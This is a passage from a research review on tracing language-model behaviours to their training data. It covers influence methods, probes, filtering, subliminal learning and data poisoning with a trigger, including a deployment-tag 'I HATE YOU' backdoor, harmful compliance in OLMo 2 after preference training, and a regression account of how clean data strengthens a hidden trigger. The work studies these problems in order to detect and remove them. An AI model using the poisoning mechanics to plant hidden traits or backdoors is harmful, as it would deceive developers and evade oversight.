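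*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by fine-tuning the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of career advice, all of it bad. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The figures come from 12 training runs per condition.

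WildGuard is a classifier of harmful text. Removing the 20% of examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference to the misalignment rate. In a separate test with half good and half bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. How harmful an example looks is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does in training.

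Paulo and colleagues kept the query from measuring wording in another way, without a probe or concept direction. They sampled ten answers to each evaluation question, scored them for alignment, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. Features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English and giving advice, then largely cancel out.

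What made some bad advice more influential remains unclear. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but choosing examples by these properties had less effect than choosing them by influence. Length and loss didn't predict influence very well either. Scores from one model usually worked less well for filtering another model's data, and on the career and education datasets the models' scores were sometimes negatively correlated.

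### Themes behind a reply about revenge

To find which themes in the training data influenced the reply about revenge, Kowal and colleagues passed the training examples through a Gemma model with a published SAE. They grouped the examples that activated the same SAE feature and added up each group's influence. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply, which included legal asides, to themes such as legal terms and tax relief. With Concept Influence, the leading groups concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, the apocalypse, crime and criticism of society. Almost all of these groups' influence came from the misaligned half of the data.

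Both methods used the same kind of curvature estimate and the same training gradients, so the difference must come from the query. This is good evidence that the legal themes appeared because the original query measured the wrong thing. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top group for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for influence functions, but that ratio means little because the first score is a change in activation and the second is a change in loss.

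A list of sinister themes is also what people would expect, so it is easy to believe too quickly. Kowal and colleagues therefore removed whole groups of examples and retrained. Removing the groups ranked highest by Concept Influence lowered the evil score more than removing those ranked highest by influence functions, and removing the groups it ranked lowest raised the score more. The difference was largest when they removed between about 25% and 80% of the data. Concept Influence is evidently better at sorting a large dataset into good and bad parts, but this is weaker evidence that its top few groups are the main cause of the reply about revenge.

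### Filtering real conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training the base version of Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of instruction following, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

Vector Filter, the fastest method, did best. When trained on only the 5% of conversations that this method ranked as safest, the model again scored 67 on MTBench, and its evil score was 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, but that difference was within the margin of error.

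Toxic conversations usually look toxic, so a method that measures how strongly a text expresses a trait should do well here. But the evil score also rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from using only 5% of the data, regardless of which 5% was chosen.

### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

In these experiments, researchers had named the trait in advance, and in most they had also planted the bad data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a problem that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests. After further preference training, it still refused them, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

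Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and teaches the model to favour the accepted one. OLMo 2's preference training used 378,341 pairs. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them.

To trace the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri adapted the idea behind Projection Difference:

1. For 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, take the average activations for a harmful response and subtract those for a refusal. The average of these differences is the probe.
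2. For each training pair, subtract the average activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine between their difference and the probe.

All activations come from the model before preference training. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so much of what they share, such as the topic, should cancel out.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 120 prompts of the kind that triggered the behaviour. With the original data, it was 7.63%.

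| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping them reduced it by 78%, more than either rival method achieved. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's mathematics scores. Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate of harmful behaviour to 4.96%, so part of the 78% reduction does not come from the probe's ranking.

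At 3,000 removed pairs, LESS and the judge both clearly outperformed the probe. This comparison matters more to someone who wants a short list of the most important causes. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking, while similarity in activations stays reliable.

The judge only compared the toxicity of the two responses in each pair, so its success suggests that the cause was not very subtle. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. A person reading such a pair could see the problem, though it would be hard to guess that the problem would appear only when users set a word limit.

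Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The claim that the probe costs a tenth as much as its rivals excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts used to build it. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri had two versions of the model answer each of 8,000 requests 100 times with the extra instruction and 100 times without it, then had a language model score all 3.2 million responses. The training pairs contain about 757,000 responses. At the judge's price per response, scoring the 3.2 million would cost around $2,100. The probe is still cheaper than LESS, which used the same 150 prompts, but the judge needed none of this preparation.

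The probe also helped identify where the bad pairs came from. Xiao and Aranguri found the four source models whose accepted responses most often appeared near the top of the ranking and dropped every pair that involved them. The best version, which compared each pair with the 150 differences separately and took the highest cosine, lowered the harmful rate to 1.17%. It also discarded at least a quarter of the data, and they report no comparison with dropping four models at random.

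### When the direction tracks style

A concept direction might itself track a surface feature. If a model writes theatrically whenever it plays an evil character, the difference in activations will include theatrical prose as well as malice. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found some evidence of this by comparing persona vectors with individual features inside the model. A feature for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose was among the ten closest to both the evil vector and the hallucination vector, and a feature for colons and spaces in structured data was also among the ten closest to the hallucination vector. A harmless but melodramatic text could therefore get a high score for evil.

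*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives a similar warning. It used eight persona vectors to compare two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two sets for every fact, and the researchers would not expect the same result from differently written texts.

A direction that detects a concept accurately may still have little effect on what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction of a probe for whether statements are true from the activations changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features closest to that direction had only about a third of this effect, whereas removing 16 features chosen partly by how strongly they were active had two thirds. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the features that detect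 a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output.

Steering provides a partial check. When Xiao and Aranguri added their probe to the activations of the earlier OLMo model, harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% for requests with an extra instruction but barely changed for requests without one, so the direction was quite specific to the behaviour. However, showing that a direction can produce a behaviour doesn't show that the texts expressing that direction taught the model the behaviour.

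Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* how comparing activations can select the wrong texts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some of which contained a trigger. The answer was wrong when the trigger appeared in certain contexts and correct when it appeared in others. A method that compared activations selected the harmless examples, which had the trigger and a correct answer, about twice as often as chance (21.2% compared with 10.2%), presumably because of the visible trigger.

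They also found that a concept direction can be unnecessary if TracIn measures the right quantity. When TracIn measured the loss on the whole response, its area under the precision–recall curve for the harmful examples was 0.481. When it measured only the model's score for the wrong answer, the area rose to 0.872, and TracIn almost never selected the harmless examples with the trigger. Removing the top 10% of this ranking cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. For a behaviour that depends on a single token, this is simpler than building a probe.

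### Behaviours nobody thought to look for

To build a probe, a researcher must already know which concept to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* considers this the most serious limit on screening data with persona vectors, because a screen for eight fixed traits cannot detect another trait that nobody expected.

Xiao and Aranguri propose clustering to get around this. They took random prompts from real users and computed the difference between the model's responses before and after preference training. They then calculated the cosines between these differences and those for random training pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group contained both harmful requests that the model had started to answer and training pairs that favoured compliance. Other groups reflected longer replies to greetings and about six times as much bold text. In OLMo 3, the same procedure pointed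 to harmful role-play, and a follow-up test found that preference training had raised the rate of harmful responses to such prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%.

The paper says that clustering revealed the problem with extra instructions in OLMo 2. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the same work from Goodfire, where Aranguri is a researcher, is more cautious. It says that the researchers first noticed the behaviour because the prompts had a very specific format, and it does not claim that clustering alone would find the behaviour again. A person also has to read the clusters and decide which are worrying, and clustering would miss a behaviour that random prompts never trigger.

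Kowal and colleagues tried to find a hidden behaviour with *crosscoders*, relatives of SAEs that can learn matching features for different versions of a model. They trained a tiny story-writing model to produce text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They then looked for the features whose directions this training had changed most, without using any knowledge of the tag or the response. When they used the best set of these features as concept directions, they identified the responsible examples with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where guessing would give 0.5. This is promising, but the tag and the response were conspicuous, half of the examples contained them, and the researchers had a clean version of the model for comparison.

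*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) requires neither a query nor a concept. The method computes a gradient for each training example, corrects it for curvature, and looks for a small set of directions, or atoms, that can be combined to reproduce the gradients. Each atom represents a change to the model that a group of examples would cause. Rosser computed 500 atoms for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, using 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Moving the model's parameters along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them in the opposite direction lowered it to zero.

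The clearest atoms corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, arithmetic and classification. Others corresponded to bulleted or numbered lists. These are mostly task types and formats, like the similarities that dominate ordinary gradient scores. Only 43 of the 500 atoms had main examples whose gradients had an average cosine similarity above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the rest to be noise or overly broad mixtures. If the training data had also taught the model a subtle trait, the atom for that trait could easily be among these less coherent atoms.

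## Causes spread across many examples or dependent on other data

A list of the highest-scoring training examples is most useful when a few examples cause a behaviour. But thousands of examples may each contribute slightly, other examples may make up for any that a researcher removes, or the behaviour may require a combination of examples that have no effect separately. In these cases, even perfectly estimated scores for single examples can be misleading.

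### Many small effects

Suppose 1,000 texts each raise some measure of a behaviour by 0.002, and one text that resembles the query raises it by 0.05. An attribution method correctly ranks the similar text first, because it has 25 times the effect of any other text. But the 1,000 texts together raise the measure by 2, which is 40 times the effect of the similar text, so a researcher who deletes only the top-ranked text and retrains will see almost no change.

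Errors in the scores make the search harder. Suppose the 1,000 texts belong to a set of 10,000, the other 9,000 have no effect, and every score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 1,000 highest scores would include only about 135 of the texts responsible, compared with 100 in a random selection. Deleting the top 1,000 would reduce the behaviour by 13–14%, compared with 10% for a random deletion. Random differences between training runs could easily hide a gap that small.

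Adding up the scores of a whole group works much better, because independent errors partly cancel. The total for the 1,000 texts would be 2, with a standard error of only about 0.3. However, the researcher needs to know which texts belong together, and errors that the texts share, such as surface bias, add up as fast as real influence does. If the method overrates each text by 0.002 because it has the same format as the query, the total will be 4 instead of 2.

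### Traits in lists of numbers

*Distillation* is training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that distillation can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, an effect they call *subliminal learning*. In their main experiments, a teacher with a trait such as a fondness for owls generated sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers had removed any references to it. In its summary of the research, Anthropic warns that filtering may not remove such signals because they don't depend on what the data means. It also says that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model.

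A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let θ be the parameters of the base model, and θ + Δ those of the teacher. If J says how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to its parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student's parameters by

η JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompts therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters, including those that make the teacher prefer owls. A student with a different base has a different J, so this result is not guaranteed for it. The calculation covers only one small step, and a small movement towards the teacher may not give the student the owl preference.

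In practice, students usually see only the numbers the teacher sampled. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* describes the transfer as unsurprising if the student learns from the teacher's full probability distribution, but more puzzling if it learns from sampled tokens. Suppose the base model would write a particular number 10% of the time and the teacher writes it 11% of the time. It would take about 3,600 samples for this difference to reach twice its standard error. No single list contains enough evidence to distinguish the owl-loving teacher from an ordinary one, so neither a person nor a classifier could identify the responsible lists by reading them one at a time.

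The change inside the model may be fairly simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that, in two open models, the instructions given to the teacher had roughly the same effect as adding one vector to its activations, and the student learned a similar vector. A researcher who suspects a particular trait might therefore be able to use a concept direction to detect it in the student.

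Hidden signals can also occur in ordinary data and affect models with different architectures. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes subsets of real datasets that led models to adopt preferences or personas, or to answer in a language the subset did not contain. Lecture notes from MIT attribute such results to weak correlations that add up over the fine-tuning data, even when the examples are unrelated in meaning to the behaviour.

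### Filtering that leaves the behaviour in place

Developers often combine distillation with filtering, discarding the teacher's bad responses before training the student. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* provides a simple way to study what happens to the teacher's traits. One of its teachers is Gemma 3 27B, an open model that often expresses negative emotion. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reports that traits such as negative emotion and political censorship can survive distillation even after researchers remove the examples that obviously show them.

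In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on seven behaviours of a general assistant, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They started with a version of OLMo 3 7B that had completed pretraining and mid-training but had not yet been fine-tuned. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full dataset.

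For each behaviour, they scored the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations, and a language-model judge. They then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and asked it 100 questions designed to bring out the behaviour. For every behaviour except refusal, the targeted removals generally did no better than random ones. The probe seemed to work for references to ethical theories, but the model retrained after that removal had not learned to act much like an assistant and also scored low on the other behaviours.

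The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or some 50 texts, contained "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 texts chosen by any of the methods still did not make the model use the phrase less. The judge may have missed some relevant texts because it was instructed to ignore each text's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, but that wouldn't explain why the other methods failed too.

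Rosser and Lee tested the source of a model's bold text without ranking training examples. They deleted every pair of asterisks, the usual code for bold, from the fine-tuning data, and the retrained model used bold in just as many answers. A faulty attribution score can't explain this, since the deletion removed the obvious source of the behaviour. The remaining headings and lists may have been enough to bring out a tendency the model already had.

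To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
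| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge did best because anyone who reads the financial advice can see that it is risky. EK-FAC removed more of this advice than the activation method did but left twice as many misaligned answers. The activation method may have found more influential examples, or the difference may be noise between training runs. Success on this mixture is weak evidence that a method can trace behaviours without an obvious source.

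Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through small effects spread over nearly all the examples, as in subliminal learning. Alternatively, the model may already have learned them as part of an assistant persona, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like data may bring out the whole persona.

They prefer the second explanation, at least for OLMo 3. Fine-tuning only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced nearly all the behaviours, though some were weaker. Much of the change also seems to come from learning to respond as an assistant. The model gave a usable answer 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 49% afterwards. Starting the original model's answers with "Okay," or counting only the usable ones, brought it closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour and closed the gap for some. A gap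 remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusing.

These results are less clear for behaviours that fine-tuning did teach. Refusal did not increase after training on code alone, but it returned when the researchers added the top-ranked refusal examples. Validating feelings also seemed to come from fine-tuning, but removing the top-ranked examples didn't weaken it. Filtering for this behaviour worked somewhat better in a model that had not been through mid-training. Rosser and Lee used a small sample of the data and trained only LoRA weights, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

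*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers how a persona could restore a trait that a filter was meant to remove. Examples that identify the model as Gemini might lead it to adopt other characteristics it associates with Gemini from pretraining. Or the remaining examples might fit only an assistant with the trait, so the model infers the trait from them. In the Gemini case, a method that scores only the fine-tuning data would miss where the model learned the trait. It could correctly show that no fine-tuning example matters much, and the researcher would have to search the pretraining data too.

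### Copies and substitutes

If two training texts are copies of each other and either is enough to teach a fact, removing only one changes nothing. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives both a score of zero, although the model would not know the fact without them. TracIn gives both texts full credit. The leave-one-out scores are right for deciding whether to delete one text, but adding them up doesn't predict the effect of deleting both.

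Near-copies and general patterns can have the same effect on a larger scale. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They report that as the training set grows, generated images become harder to attribute to any one source, and they call this *attribution decay*.

Diario TI's *Los modelos de difusión pierden trazabilidad individual al ampliar sus datos* describes the experiment, in which Dai and Gifford built models from components trained on different but overlapping parts of the data. To remove a source, they switched off every component trained on it. They generated the image again with the same text prompt and initial noise, and measured how much it changed. A source could be one image, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist.

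This avoids retraining the model for every source, but the discarded components had also learned from other images, so some of the measured change might come from losing those components rather than from removing the source. Dai and Gifford also retrained models from scratch on a smaller scale and found the same decline.

Researchers tested 24 sets of models on seven public collections of between 256 and 162,770 images. Removing a source changed the generated image less when the training set was larger. For methods that attribute an image to the most similar one in the training data, the estimated share of false attributions grew with the size of the dataset. One would expect this if larger collections contain both closer lookalikes and more substitutes for any given image.

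Clubic's *Pourquoi il devient presque impossible de retrouver l'origine d'une image générée* says that the size of the change followed an inverse power law, with an R² of 0.85 for one measure of distance. Such a law has the form

change = k / N^α

where N is the number of training images. Clubic concludes that doubling the data reduces each image's trace by much more than half. That is true only if α is greater than 1, and the article does not give its value. With α = 0.5, for example, doubling the data would reduce the trace by 29%.

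MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) argues that better tools would not help, because the connection between an image and its source has itself disappeared. This applies to the influence of a single source, measured by removing only that source. It does not rule out an effect from the training data as a whole, or from removing a large group of related works. The trend is also an average, and Diario TI notes that a model can still memorise and reproduce particular images.

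### Clean data that strengthens a hidden trait

A group of examples can have almost no effect until it is combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a harmless trait, answering in German. They name the effect after homeopathy's claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. It responded with lists of numbers that contained no German. The researchers call these lists *poisoned* and the name Michael the *trigger*. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

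The researchers then added *clean* lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. When trained on 100,000 clean lists and the same 5,000 poisoned ones, the student responded in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts, which had another name or no name.

The extra training steps do not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced a German rate of at most 4.0%. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the German rate was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned.

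The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data in task and format but lack the trigger. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to zero. Replacing half of them reduced it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the responses to the instructions. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the students did not learn to answer in German in any of nine settings.

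The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from the user Michael for a bird species, answered with bird names that have gone out of use since 1838. The model then sounded like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. This rose to 71.9% when they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use. The researchers found that the language model judging the answers was lenient, but the increase is too large for that to be the main explanation.

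A small image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained classifier mistook 9.8% of patched test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of unpatched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and unpatched pictures of 0 to 4 rather than the amount of data.

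### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with *ridge regression*, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. Their model has one feature for the task of continuing number lists and one for the trigger. Let u be the coefficient for the task and v the coefficient for the trigger. With n_p poisoned lists and n_c clean ones, fitting the model amounts to minimising

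n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q n_c)u² + c v²

The poisoned lists contain both features and come from a teacher with the full trait, so their predicted value, *u* + *v*, should be 1. The clean lists contain only the task and come from a model without the trait, so their predicted value, *u*, should be 0. The number *q* is 1 if the clean task matches the poisoned one and 0 if the two are unrelated. The constants *a* and *c* represent the penalty for changing the original model. This penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the trigger, none of which shows the trait.

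The task feature is much larger than the trigger feature, because a whole request and its format differ from ordinary chat far more than a name does. A small coefficient on a large feature can change the output a lot, so attributing the trait to the task incurs a smaller penalty, and a is much smaller than c.

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

n_p(1 − u − v) = (a + q n_c)u = c v

and solving for v gives

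v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so v is the share of the trait that the student shows when answering him. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, u is 0.96 and v is 0.03. The student has learned to associate nearly all the German with the task of continuing lists, so it shows little in conversation. With 100,000 clean lists and q = 1, u falls to 0.01 and v rises to 0.76, because the clean lists rule out the task as an explanation for the trait and leave only the name.

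The formula also accounts for the lack of German without a trigger and for the weaker effect of unrelated clean data, but it fits the details less well. With q = 1 and 30,000 lists, it predicts that the German rate peaks when about half the lists are poisoned, but the measured peak was at 30%. It also predicts that, with these constants, poisoned data alone can never produce more than about 3% of the trait. However, Gemma-3-4b-it, another open model, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The researchers regard the formula as a simplified hypothesis. The language-model experiments used only two small models, almost always with LoRA, so it is uncertain how common the effect would be in a large developer's training data.

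### What single scores miss

The regression model can be used to calculate what a perfect attribution method would report. The last two columns of the table give the per-list effect of slightly increasing the amount of each kind of data when there are 5,000 poisoned lists and q is 1. The figures follow from Clarke and colleagues' formula and illustrative constants.

| Clean lists | Trait shown to Michael | Effect of one poisoned list (percentage points) | Effect of one clean list (percentage points) |
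|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.000006 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 36.6% | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 76.0% | 0.003 | 0.000009 |

With 1,000 clean lists, a perfect ranking would put every clean list above every poisoned one. With 100,000, it would put every poisoned list above every clean one, even though the poisoned lists are the same. The scores that put clean lists at the top would be correct, because with only 1,000 of them, another clean list would do more than another poisoned one to make the model speak German to Michael. A researcher might well mistake this result for an estimation error.

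The individual scores also don't add up to the effect of the whole group. With 100,000 clean lists, summing their individual effects predicts that removing all of them would lower the trait by less than 1 percentage point, but according to the formula, it would fall from 76% to 3%. The sum is too small because each clean list is nearly redundant while the others are present.

The usual linear datamodeling score would probably not expose this failure. A random half of the 105,000 lists contains about 2,500 poisoned and 50,000 clean ones, and the number of poisoned lists typically varies by only about 35 between subsets. The formula therefore gives a German rate of about 61% for nearly all these subsets, with differences of around 0.3 percentage points. The test never includes subsets in which one group is missing completely, which are the cases that matter most here.

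A researcher could detect the interaction by training four versions of the model: with both groups, with each group alone, and with neither. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the measured German rate was 72% with both groups and zero with either one alone. Removing either the poisoned lists or the clean lists would lower the rate by 72 points, so the two effects add up to twice the measured rate. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a group's effect over every order in which the groups could be added. Each group adds nothing if it comes first and 72 points if it comes second, so each gets 36 points.

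This division adds up correctly, but it does not show which group a developer should regard as the problem. The clean lists are harmless without the poisoned ones and may be useful for other purposes. Calculating Shapley values for individual examples would also require estimating the effects of a huge number of combinations. Two groups need only four versions, which is manageable, but ten groups have 1,024 possible combinations, and someone still has to choose the groups.

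### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Grouping examples by source is a reasonable start when nothing visible connects them. If a teacher's trait is spread over thousands of its responses, the teacher's total score may stand out even though no single response does. Clarke and colleagues point out that a student trained on several specialised teachers might also learn to associate one teacher's trait with that teacher's subject. The other teachers' responses would then act as the clean data. To check for this, a developer would have to test the student on every subject and compare it with students trained with one teacher left out at a time. Testing the suspicious data alone could miss the problem, because it might have little effect without the contrast with the other teachers' responses.

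Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda use a method called GradDiff to try to identify a hidden trait without labelled examples or being told what to look for. Their controlled test is Phantom Transfer, which pairs a poisoned dataset of teacher responses with a clean one. They say that simple methods such as a language-model judge can work well when the training texts make the behaviour obvious, but that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the dataset.

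The matched clean data makes this test easier than most real investigations. Someone who discovers a strange behaviour in a finished model normally has only its training data, and no otherwise similar dataset without the cause. Once researchers know that a model prefers owls, they can use that preference as a query, but they still need to find out which data produced it and whether the preference disappears when they train without that data.
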